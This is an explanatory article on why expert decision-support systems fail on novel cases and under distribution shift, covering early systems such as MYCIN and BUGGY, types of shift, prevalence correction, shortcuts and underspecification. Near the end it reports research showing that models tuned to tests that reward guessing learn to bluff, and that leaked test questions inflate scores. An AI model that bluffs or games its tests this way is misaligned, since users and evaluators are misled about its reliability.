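# Robustness of expert decision-support systems to novel and shifting real-world cases

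## What are expert decision-support systems, and why were the early ones brittle?

An expert decision-support system is software that gives a professional a prediction, recommendation or answer about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, lawyers and teachers use these systems for judgements that normally take years of training, such as whether a patient is developing an infection or what grade an essay deserves. The first ones date from the 1970s. Developers build these systems from past experience, such as an expert's rules, a hospital's records or a large share of the world's written text, so the quality of the advice depends on how closely the case at hand matches that experience.

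A hospital might use software that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the risk passes a set level. If a patient is taking a new cancer drug that causes fever and a fast pulse without any infection, the software will still calculate a risk, probably a high one, even though the records used to build it include no such patient.

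Suppose a legislature changed a tenancy rule last month, and a lawyer now asks a research service whether a landlord may end that kind of tenancy. The service returns two paragraphs with citations. Unless it finds the amendment, they will state the old rule in the same assured tone as a correct answer.

A school district uses a machine to grade essays on a scale from 1 to 6. One pupil answers the question with a short satirical dialogue, a form that is rare in the few thousand essays the system learned from. A good teacher might give it a 6 or a 2. The machine gives it a score that looks no different from the score of an ordinary essay.

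In each case the output looks the same as usual, so the professional has to learn from some other source that it is poorly supported.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of expert decision-support system runs entirely on hand-written rules. Programmers interview an expert or read a statute and write what they learn as if-then statements. The user answers questions about a case, and the program returns a conclusion, often with the chain of rules that led to it.

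Prediction tools came next, as records moved onto computers. Their makers collect past cases with known outcomes, called training data, and use a statistical procedure to find the combination of measurements that best predicts the outcome. People don't write the rules themselves and often can't state them afterwards. Given the measurements for a new case, the tool returns a single score or class, such as a 12% risk of sepsis or a grade of 4.

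The newest kind is the language model, a general-purpose system trained on very large amounts of text. Users can ask it any question, and it answers in words. Its training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and the model contains nothing later. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. For the lawyer above, the answer can then account for the amendment only if the search finds it.

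### The vocabulary of testing

Makers of a prediction tool normally keep some records out of the training data as a test set. Suppose the test set for a sepsis tool holds 1,000 patients, of whom 50 developed sepsis, and the tool raises an alert for 140 patients, 40 of them with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it detects, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it correctly raises no alert, is 850 out of 950, or about 89%. Even with these fairly high figures, 100 of the 140 alerts are false, because patients without sepsis are so much more common.

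Lowering the alert level would raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. AUROC does not depend on the alert level. It is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving every reported risk would leave it unchanged, but would make the tool poorly calibrated, since a patient at 30% risk would be reported as 15%. In a well-calibrated tool, about 30% of the patients with a stated risk of 30% turn out to have sepsis.

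All these numbers describe the patients in the test set. They apply to another hospital, or to next year, to the extent that the patients are similar. A difference between the two settings is called distribution shift. Patients like the one on the new cancer drug are missing from the test set, so they don't affect any of the numbers.

### MYCIN and INTERNIST-1

The best-known early system was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis. It reasoned backwards from a possible conclusion to the evidence for it. To decide whether a given bacterium was the cause, it looked for rules with that conclusion, then for rules that would establish their conditions, and asked the doctor for information the rules couldn't supply. It gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number representing the strength of the evidence.

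On typical cases this worked very well. In a comparison described in the University of St Andrews' *Case Study* of MYCIN, eight judges marked treatment recommendations for ten sample problems. MYCIN scored highest, with 65, while five members of the Stanford medical faculty scored 40 to 60 and a student scored 30. But ten problems from the program's own specialty are weak evidence for any wider claim. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book by MYCIN's builders, says that they meant to try the program on hospital wards, which might have provided broader evidence, but never did. They retired its knowledge of infectious disease in 1978.

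According to the same chapter, MYCIN chose from a fixed list of 120 organisms, and rules tied only 25 of them directly to evidence. For the rest, it relied on tables and earlier cultures. The method suited problems in a "closed world", where a limited vocabulary covers everything the program may need to describe. If an organism outside the list caused an infection, MYCIN could only misidentify it as one of the 120 or fail to identify it.

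Another, less visible weakness was that MYCIN stored every kind of knowledge in the same form, as rules. A rule could record a fact about a drug that holds everywhere, such as that streptomycin can cause deafness, or a coincidence, such as that left-handed patients at one hospital had more *E. coli* infections. The program could not tell which rules would still hold at another hospital.

John McCarthy (1996) gave an example of MYCIN failing on a case beyond its limits. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. McCarthy adds that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea as well. That is a fair defence of a system that only advises, but it holds only if the physician already knows what the advice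 leaves out.

The physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople designed INTERNIST-1 for breadth at the University of Pittsburgh in the same decade. It covered about 500 diseases of internal medicine, each with a weighted list of findings. Covering more diseases leaves fewer cases outside a program's knowledge but does not eliminate them. In 1982 the builders judged INTERNIST-1 too unreliable for clinical use, partly because it could not reason about anatomy or how an illness develops.

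### A statute as a program

Law looked like easier ground, since the rules are already on paper. In the summer of 1983 a student at Imperial College, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a form of logic that a computer could run, without any expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, put the result at about 500 rules, of which some 150 fitted on the microcomputer they had. Two of them, in simplified form, are enough to show both the strength of the method and the trouble with it:

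- **Rule 1.** A person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom on or after 1 January 1983 to a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the country.
- **Rule 2.** A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom on or after that date counts as meeting rule 1, unless someone shows the contrary.

The rules cover Peter, who was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983. The program starts from the conclusion that Peter is a citizen and works back to the facts needed to establish it: a place of birth, a date and a qualifying parent. The user enters that Peter's father, William, held the older citizenship of the United Kingdom and Colonies, with a right to live in Britain, on 31 December 1982. Another rule made such people British citizens the next day, so William qualifies and Peter is a citizen. The program prints each step on request.

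Under the most direct translation of rule 2, the program denies citizenship to an abandoned baby whose parents are unknown, although the Act is meant to grant it. The program's language, Prolog, treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. With no known parents to check, the program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It therefore treats the missing information as proof that the baby has no qualifying parent, which is the contrary showing that rule 2 mentions, and it denies citizenship without an error message.

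Sergot and colleagues noticed this problem and fixed it by having the program check the parents' status only after someone has identified both of them. They also found a case that the Act itself doesn't handle. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the earlier conclusion should be withdrawn, but the Act makes no provision for that, so a program that translates it faithfully has the same gap.

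Elsewhere the program handled undefined terms rather well. The Act requires "good character" in places without defining it (lawyers call this open texture), so the program could answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character and leave that part to the user. Updating the rules was harder. One section of the Act lets a child become legitimate through the parents' later marriage, so whether a man counts as a child's father depends on the date, and the team had to rewrite every rule that mentioned a parent in its conditions. Once there were hundreds of rules, the team found that the ease of making a change was largely a matter of luck.

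### BUGGY and the pupil nobody had thought of

The early landmark in education was BUGGY, a model of errors in arithmetic that John Seely Brown and Richard Burton presented to a wide readership in 1978. It was based on the idea that pupils who get sums wrong are often following a wrong procedure consistently. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who adds 2975 and 1828 and gets 3191. Whenever a column comes to ten or more, he writes down the digit he should carry and drops the other one. His teacher had thought that his mistakes were random and that he also had trouble with word problems.

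BUGGY broke a skill such as subtraction into small steps and attached two or three faulty versions, or bugs, to each correct step. The program could switch bugs on, alone or in combination, until it reproduced a pupil's answers. For example, a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, gets 14222 for 15300 − 9522 instead of 5778, and so does the program when it runs with that bug.

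The network has to contain everything a pupil could misunderstand. Brown and colleagues mention a pupil who writes 9s and then misreads them as 7s. If the model of addition leaves out the copying of the problem, the program can never diagnose that child. People had to extend the catalogue by hand. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) describes running thousands of pupils' tests through the system and searching the unexplained errors for new bugs. Brown and VanLehn thought the catalogue was nearly complete. In *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, Orey and Burton (1992) reported that the subtraction programs, taken as a family, failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

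One reason is that children improvise, and each improvisation can be a new bug. Brown and VanLehn observe that a pupil who gets stuck halfway through a sum invents a way to carry on, where a typical program would stop.

### Brittleness and the common-sense remedy

By the mid-1980s the field called this problem brittleness. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, adopted McCarthy's definition of a "brittle" system as one that is hard to extend beyond the scope its designers had in mind and usually does not recognise its own limitations. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, retell two standard examples. A skin-disease program, given the particulars of a 1969 Chevrolet with reddish-brown spots, diagnoses measles. A loan program approves an applicant who reports being 18 and having held the same job for twenty years.

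Lenat and colleagues thought that human experts avoid this brittleness because, when their specialist knowledge runs out, they can turn to general facts, then to common sense (an object cannot be in two places at once), and then to analogies from distant fields. A baffled doctor, for example, might think of a disease as an enemy to contain. The researchers proposed giving computers the same fallbacks. In the CYC project, which started in 1984, the team planned to enter common knowledge by hand and expected to need at least a million facts.

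The Cyc team entered common-sense knowledge by hand because they believed a program could not learn from text until it had common sense. Books leave out what every reader knows, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Shepherd began with little chance of success but saw no alternative. After two decades, Panton and colleagues were still describing work that remained.

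Even a finished CYC would have prevented only some of the failures above. Common-sense knowledge would have caught the errors in the Chevrolet and 18-year-old cases, and perhaps in the cholera case. It would have helped much less with the abandoned baby, where the program mishandled a missing fact, or with a child whose misconception no researcher had yet catalogued.

Language models used the approach that the CYC team had ruled out. They learned a great deal of common sense from text, without a hand-built foundation. Current models have no difficulty with a rusty car or an impossible employment history. They also do not need a new set of rules for each profession, so the first half of McCarthy's definition, the narrow scope, mostly no longer applies.

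Like language models, the old programs did not recognise their limits, but a person could find those limits by reading the program. A doctor could go through MYCIN's 120 organisms and see what was missing. When no combination of bugs reproduced a child's answers, the teacher got no diagnosis rather than a misleading one. A language model has no such list to inspect, and it usually answers questions beyond its knowledge as fluently as any others.

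In BUGGY, each bug affects only the step to which its programmer attached it, and a recent descendant of the system suggests how much that restriction mattered. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small language models to imitate a pupil with a single misconception in algebra, such as multiplying only the first term inside a bracket. The models also made the mistake in problems where it didn't apply, and got worse at solving those problems correctly. The researchers had to mix correct solutions into the training data to confine the error to the relevant problems, though a 25% share was enough.

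## When is a case novel, and when has the distribution shifted?

A distribution describes how often each kind of case, together with its correct answer, occurs in some setting. Distribution shift is a difference between two distributions, so it concerns a whole stream of cases, while novelty concerns a single case. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A hospital can admit one patient unlike any in its records during an otherwise ordinary month. A bad flu season can make a tool's probabilities wrong even if no patient is unusual.

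### Two ways to split a distribution

Let x stand for everything a system receives about a case, such as a patient's measurements, the facts in a lawyer's question or the text of an essay. Let y stand for the correct answer. Then p(x, y) is the share of all cases that have both the description x and the answer y, and there are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x) = p(x|y) · p(y)

The bar means "given". In the first split, p(x) is the share of cases that look like x, and p(y|x) is the share of those cases whose answer is y. In the second, p(y) is the share of all cases whose answer is y (doctors call this prevalence), and p(x|y) is the share of those cases that look like x. If 30% of patients have a fever and 20% of feverish patients have sepsis, then 6% of patients have both. The second split gives the same 6% if 8% of the same patients have sepsis, because 75% of those with sepsis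 then have a fever.

The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates), p(x), changes, but p(y|x) does not. Different cases arrive, but any given case still has the same answer as before. For example, a retirement village opens near a hospital, and many more of the hospital's patients are over 80. A legal research service built mostly on questions about flats gets a run of questions about farm tenancies, while the law on both stays the same. An essay grader receives work from a cohort in which many pupils are still learning English, but the marking scheme hasn't changed.

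Covariate shift can be present from the first day. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students instead. A classifier could then separate the sick from the healthy almost perfectly because students differ from older patients in age, hormones, diet and drinking, but these differences would not help it diagnose real patients. The company had consulted the textbook's writers, who doubted that any conventional method could correct the problem.

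In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flu becoming more common in winter. A flu patient in January still has much the same symptoms as one in October. A law firm may use a tool for finding relevant documents first in a case where one document in ten is relevant, then in a case where one in 200 is. A screening test for dyslexia may move from ordinary schools to a specialist school, where far more pupils have dyslexia but those who have it show the same signs.

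In concept shift, the right answer to the same case changes, so p(y|x) changes. The strict definition also requires p(x) to stay the same. For example, psychiatrists may revise the criteria for an illness, and a patient who met them last year no longer does. Similarly, a legislature might amend the rule on ending a tenancy, or an examination board might decide that spelling will no longer count towards the grade.

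These definitions overlap because label shift can also change p(y|x). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) explain in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the probability of flu given a cough can rise during an outbreak, even though the definition of flu hasn't changed. This happens because x doesn't fully determine y. Many illnesses cause a cough, and when flu is more common, it accounts for more of the coughs. If x did fully determine y, a change in prevalence would leave p(y|x) unchanged, and *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that the change could then count as both covariate shift and label shift. Usage also varies. Dolin and colleagues list a change in prevalence as a cause of concept drift, their name for concept shift, though it is the textbook case of label shift.

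The direction of causation helps determine which kind of shift to assume. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural assumption in diagnosis. The text of an essay determines its grade and the facts of a tenancy determine its legal position, so covariate shift is more natural there. Covariate shift assumes that p(y|x) has stayed the same, which Dolin and colleagues say practitioners typically cannot verify without testing for it explicitly.

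### The same alert at a lower prevalence

Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A hospital tests it on wards where 10% of patients develop sepsis and then uses it on wards where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| All alerts | 170 | 114 |
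| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

A nurse who used to find sepsis behind almost half of the alerts now finds it behind one in seven. The model is unchanged, though she might reasonably suspect a software fault. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards because neither patients with sepsis nor patients without it look any different from before.

A tool that reports probabilities has the same problem, and here there is a simple correction. With p for the old setting and p′ for the new one, it is:

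p′(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · p′(y) / p(y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The user calculates the right-hand side for each possible answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, by which the old score p(y|x) equals p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x). Dividing by p(y) removes the old prevalence, and multiplying by p′(y) puts in the new one. Label shift doesn't change p(x|y), and the rescaling cancels p(x) because it is the same for every answer.

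Take a patient with a score of 50% on the old wards. For sepsis, the right-hand side is 0.50 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.10. For no sepsis, it is 0.50 × 0.98 / 0.90, or about 0.544. The corrected probability of sepsis is 0.10 / 0.644, which is about 16%.

The correction matters most for doubtful cases. It would lower a score of 99% on the old wards only to about 95%. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes more generally that an uncorrected model may still do well when the two groups of patients are easy to tell apart.

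The same work notes that developers often create label shift themselves by over-representing a rare disease in the training data. If half the training patients had sepsis, a score of 50% would mean a risk of only 2% on the new wards.

Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tried the correction in *ARMD-Predict*, using data from four US medical centres. Their models estimate whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic before the laboratory results are back, and resistance is more common at some hospitals than at others. For each centre, they trained models on the other three, applied them to that centre and corrected for its resistance rate. Calibration improved in 15 of the 20 combinations of centre and model, and the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.044 to 0.033. In four of the five combinations that did not improve, the resistance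 rate differed from that in the training data by less than three percentage points, so there was little to correct.

The gains were larger when the researchers resampled the data to imitate a hospital with 40% resistance, with the median gap falling from 0.20 to 0.06. But in the test on the four centres, they used the test patients' true resistance rate, which a real hospital would have to estimate.

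The formula also assumes that the old scores were well calibrated, so *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends calibrating them first. The formula corrects only for prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) notes that such a correction ignores changes in how a hospital acquires its images and in how a disease appears in them, so a hospital still has to validate the result on its own cases.

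### What makes a single case novel

A case can be novel because of its inputs or because of its answer. Its inputs are novel when p(x) was almost zero in the training distribution, so the training data contained almost nothing like them, as with the patient on the new cancer drug and the pupil's satirical dialogue. Its answer is novel when the correct y is not among the answers the system can give, as with an infection by an organism outside MYCIN's list of 120.

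A case can have a novel answer even when its inputs are ordinary. A new virus may cause the same cough and fever as older ones, and a tool that must divide all its probability among known diseases will give all of it to wrong ones. The prevalence correction cannot fix this, because p(y) for the new disease was zero in training and the formula would divide by zero. Lipton and colleagues therefore require every answer that occurs in the new setting to occur in the training data too.

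Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "semantic shift" both for cases that need a new answer and for cases where the right answer has changed. Their example is a fox shown to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog". The two problems are worth separating because they need different fixes. The classifier needs a third option, while a legal decision-support system facing an amended law already has the right answer among its options and needs new examples or documents to reach it.

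A case can also be novel even if each of its features is familiar, because p(x) is the probability of the whole description. Suppose four traits, such as pregnancy or a past transplant, each occur independently in 5% of patients. A database of 100,000 patients will then hold about 5,000 with each trait, but on average fewer than one with all four. Checking one trait at a time would not flag such a patient. A model can still work out the patient's risk from patients with only one or two of the traits if each trait simply adds its own amount to the risk, but not if one trait changes how another affects the risk.

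The antibiotic data show that even a large collection can have too few results for many kinds of case. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues grouped 7.4 million results by antibiotic, specimen type, and whether the patient was in hospital or an outpatient. They considered a combination usable if it had at least 500 results, including at least 25 resistant and 25 susceptible ones. Of 445 combinations, 196 did not meet these criteria. Some of those probably involve drugs that are rare everywhere, but the specimen types and care settings are all common. Together the 196 combinations held less than 1% of the results, so a model could do badly on all of them with little effect on its overall test score.

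Researchers must choose how close to zero p(x) has to be before a case counts as novel. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that nobody can set an absolute boundary in advance, because that would require a perfect detector. They define the boundary separately for each experiment.

### Flag the unfamiliar input, or handle it?

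Researchers disagree about what a system should do under covariate shift. In one experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained models to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without the ink marks that doctors often draw around a lesion. They then tested whether detectors could pick out photographs with ink. The ink doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant, so one could argue that a good classifier should ignore it. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives some support to that view: a sufficiently powerful model may generalise well under covariate shift, because the relation it has to learn is the same. But Anthony and colleagues report that such marks do degrade the performance of real models.

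Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of covariate shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every new input is of a kind that could have occurred in training. Developers can then use the ratio p′(x)/p(x) to give more weight to the training cases that have become more common. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for inputs that lie outside the training region. For these inputs, p(x) is zero and the ratio is infinite, so reweighting is impossible. In the terms used above, they are novel as well as shifted.

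Jaziri and colleagues also argue against treating every flagged input alike, since a corrupted image may need to be discarded while an unfamiliar but valid one may be worth learning from. Tamang and colleagues want systems to generalise where only the inputs have changed and to reject cases whose answer is new. That seems the sensible aim, but it requires evidence about the particular system. Flagging is the safer choice until tests show that the system handles the change. If tests show that a skin classifier works just as well with ink in the picture, for example, flagging ink only gives doctors extra work.

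### What the inputs alone cannot reveal

Confirmed answers are slow and expensive to collect, so an institution would like to know from the inputs alone whether its system still works. This is impossible under pure concept shift. Suppose lawyers ask the same mix of questions in the month before an amendment and the month after it. Anything a monitor calculates from the questions will be the same in both months, apart from chance variation. This includes the system's answers and its confidence in them, because an unchanged system computes those from the questions too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general form of this argument and checks it by simulation. When only p(y|x) changed, none of its monitoring measures changed.

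Many real changes affect the questions people ask as well as the correct answers. An amendment is likely to prompt many questions about it, which shifts p(x) in a way a monitor can detect. Lawyers can also read about the amendment in the news, which is evidence from outside the stream of questions and takes far less effort to get than correct answers.

Even a visible change in the inputs can be ambiguous. This would be the case if the share of patients triggering the sepsis alert on the original wards rose from 17% to 31%, while nobody had confirmed any diagnoses and the hospital knew only whether each patient had triggered the alert.

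The hospital's data are identical under covariate shift and label shift, but the system's accuracy differs. Under covariate shift, 47% of alerts are still correct, and about 82% of all patients get the right result, down from 89%. Under label shift, the prevalence must have risen to 30%, because 80% of the 300 patients with the condition plus 10% of the 700 without it makes 310 alerts. Then 240 of the 310 alerts are correct, or 77%, and 87% of all patients get the right result.

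Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, even someone who knew the whole of the old distribution and the new p(x) could work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only by making assumptions strong enough to fix the new p(y|x). No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled cases therefore works under every kind of shift. Such methods can still be useful. Garg and colleagues propose one that sets a confidence threshold on old data and then counts how many new cases exceed it. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But those benchmarks contain only particular kinds of shift, and the proof shows that the method must fail under some others.

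### What "distribution" means for a language model

All these definitions compare a new setting with a training distribution. For a prediction tool, the training data is a table of records that its makers can inspect. The makers of most leading language models don't disclose the training text, which is also far too long to read. An outsider therefore can't calculate p(x) for a legal question, or be sure that a supposedly new test case wasn't in the training data. Anthony and colleagues left large pretrained models out of their experiments because the pretraining data probably included their public test images or similar ones.

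A language model that classifies cases without task-specific training also has no answer frequencies, p(y), to put into the prevalence correction. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) substituted the average of the model's own predictions over a sample of cases. With one commercial model, this lowered the calibration error under shift by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets with the largest initial error. It made no significant difference on the other three datasets. Recalibrating with correct answers worked much better.

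Another approach is to pick a smaller distribution that can be inspected. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared users' prompts with the prompts used for fine-tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They took English prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and divided them by date, type of user and place. They then measured how similar the groups were with MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other. Prompts from different types of user scored 0.61, those from different periods 0.54 and those from different places only 0.05.

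To test whether this mattered, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three fairly small models on prompts from one group and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the same model fine-tuned on prompts from the test group, and judged which were better. Models tuned on earlier prompts lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models tuned on prompts from other types of user lost 87%, and models tuned on prompts from other places lost 88%. Seegmiller and Preum report the average loss rate, 73%, as a performance drop in their abstract, but it doesn't measure how many answers were wrong.

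Prompts differed least between types of user, but the models lost almost as often across user types as across places. The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, at least when comparing different kinds of shift. The study's design may explain some of this. In the comparison over time, the opponent had also trained on the earlier months, so the two models had more in common than in the other comparisons. All the models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models, and the prompts came from the general public, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform for a doctor in 2026.

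The method transfers to other settings more easily than the numbers do. A hospital or law firm can't inspect a language model's training data, but it can measure how much this month's questions differ from the ones it used to test the model before buying it. This measurement only tracks p(x), the distribution of questions, so it would miss a change in the law if the questions stayed the same.

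## Why does a high test score not guarantee good judgement on new cases?

Developers usually pick the test set at random from the same records as the training data, so a pattern in the training data also holds in the test set, even if it is peculiar to one hospital or one year. A high score shows that the system found patterns that work on cases like those in the records, but not which patterns it found.

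### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Training can't separate shortcuts from real medical knowledge, because both reduce the error.

In the classic study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did. Recognising the hospital therefore helped greatly in predicting pneumonia. Networks trained to identify the hospital were right more than 99.9% of the time, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an image.

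In a set of images from two hospitals, about nine in ten of those showing pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about a fifth of those without it. Ranking the images by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.86. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.93 on new images from the same hospitals, but 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana.

A shortcut can also look like a medical fact. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but this was because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A tool that sent these patients home would have denied them the care that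 kept their death rate low.

No random test set could have exposed this rule, since the test patients had received the same care, and the rule raised the score. The researchers noticed it only because one of their models consisted of readable rules. They then chose a simpler model with an AUROC of 0.77 over their most accurate one, a neural network at 0.86, because they could see what the simpler model had learned.

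Newer models have the same weakness. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, trained models on the records of three hospital systems to predict death, readmission and sudden deterioration. The standard model had an AUROC of 0.865 at those hospitals and 0.819 at a fourth, and its average calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.055. A simple classifier could identify a patient's hospital 72% of the time from the model's internal features alone. A model first pretrained to fill in hidden parts of the records did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.812 at the fourth hospital, and the classifier could identify the hospital from that model's features 78% of the time.

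Zhang and Li then trained a second network to guess the hospital from the features and penalised the main model whenever the guess was right. They also penalised it if each hospital needed a different final formula. The hospital became much harder to identify (40%), and the AUROC at the fourth hospital rose to 0.842, recovering about half of the drop, with no loss at the other three. But the method assumes that a hospital's habits affect what goes into the record but not what happens to the patient. The asthma rule breaks that assumption because the hospitals' habits kept those patients alive.

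### Underspecification

Sometimes the data simply don't settle which model is right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and γ the share of infected people who recover each day. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people I grows as:

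dI/dt ≈ (β − γ) · I

We can estimate only the difference between the transmission rate β and the recovery rate γ from early case counts. A model with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 and another with β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4 both predict growth of 20% a day, so they would get the same score on a test set drawn from the first weeks. But the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease depends on the ratio β/γ, according to z = 1 − exp(−(β/γ) · z). That share is 94% in the first model and 58% in the second.

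Large neural networks have millions of such undetermined quantities, and a random number chosen at the start of training determines many of them. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks to detect eye disease in diabetics from photographs of the retina, changing only that number between runs. The networks were almost equally accurate on the usual test set, but their accuracy varied far more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who picks the network with the best score on the usual test is therefore choosing more or less at random for the new camera.

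People who use a language model don't retrain it, but how they put the question can matter in a similar way. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 school science questions to 15 fairly small models in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. For each model, the study calculated how reliably one configuration shows which questions are hard for it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model, and even accurate models could be unstable. Two prompts may therefore give a model nearly the same overall score even though it gets different questions wrong. Averaging results over all 32 configurations raised the reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

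### Rare facts

A language model learns a fact mostly through repetition in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting, for each trivia question, how many training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. BLOOM, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten such documents and more than 55% with ten thousand. Frequency itself seems to improve accuracy, rather than just being higher for easier questions, because a smaller model trained without some of these documents did worse on the corresponding questions.

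BLOOM is long obsolete, and current models get far more facts right, but there is still a limit to their accuracy on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derived this limit in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning comes from a wartime method for estimating how many species a naturalist has yet to see. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably many more that haven't been seen at all, and the same is true of facts. The limit applies to a model that always answers, so a model can avoid it by answering "I don't know" or by looking the fact up.

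Much professional knowledge is of this kind. Nobody can work out the notice period in one town's housing by-law from the by-laws of other towns, and the interaction between two rarely used drugs may be described in only one case report. An ordinary test set contains few such facts, just as it contains few of the rare combinations in the antibiotic data, so getting them wrong barely lowers the score.

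### Leaked questions

Published test questions end up on websites, and from there in training data. A model may then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. To measure this effect, Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems that matched a well-known set of school arithmetic questions in style and difficulty (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some families of models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. The scores of models that were better at reproducing the old questions word for word tended to drop more. The strongest models of the day did almost as well on the new problems, which suggests that they had learned arithmetic whether or not they had also seen the old questions.

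*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) supports the same conclusion for work closer to a profession. It tested leading models on questions about 238 business cases, some about real companies and some fictional. If the models relied on memory, they should have scored higher on the real companies, since they may have read what happened to them. Average scores on the two kinds of case differed by only 1.9 points, and the difference was not meaningful after adjusting for discipline and question type, though some disciplines had larger gaps. The result weakens the memory explanation but doesn't rule it out, because business schools reuse fictional cases for years and those can leak too.

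### Rewards for guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a model should always guess, since even a 10% chance of a point is better than none. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune their models to such tests train them to bluff. They propose a different rule: state a confidence threshold t in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

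p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is 30% sure should expect to lose 1.8 points by answering.

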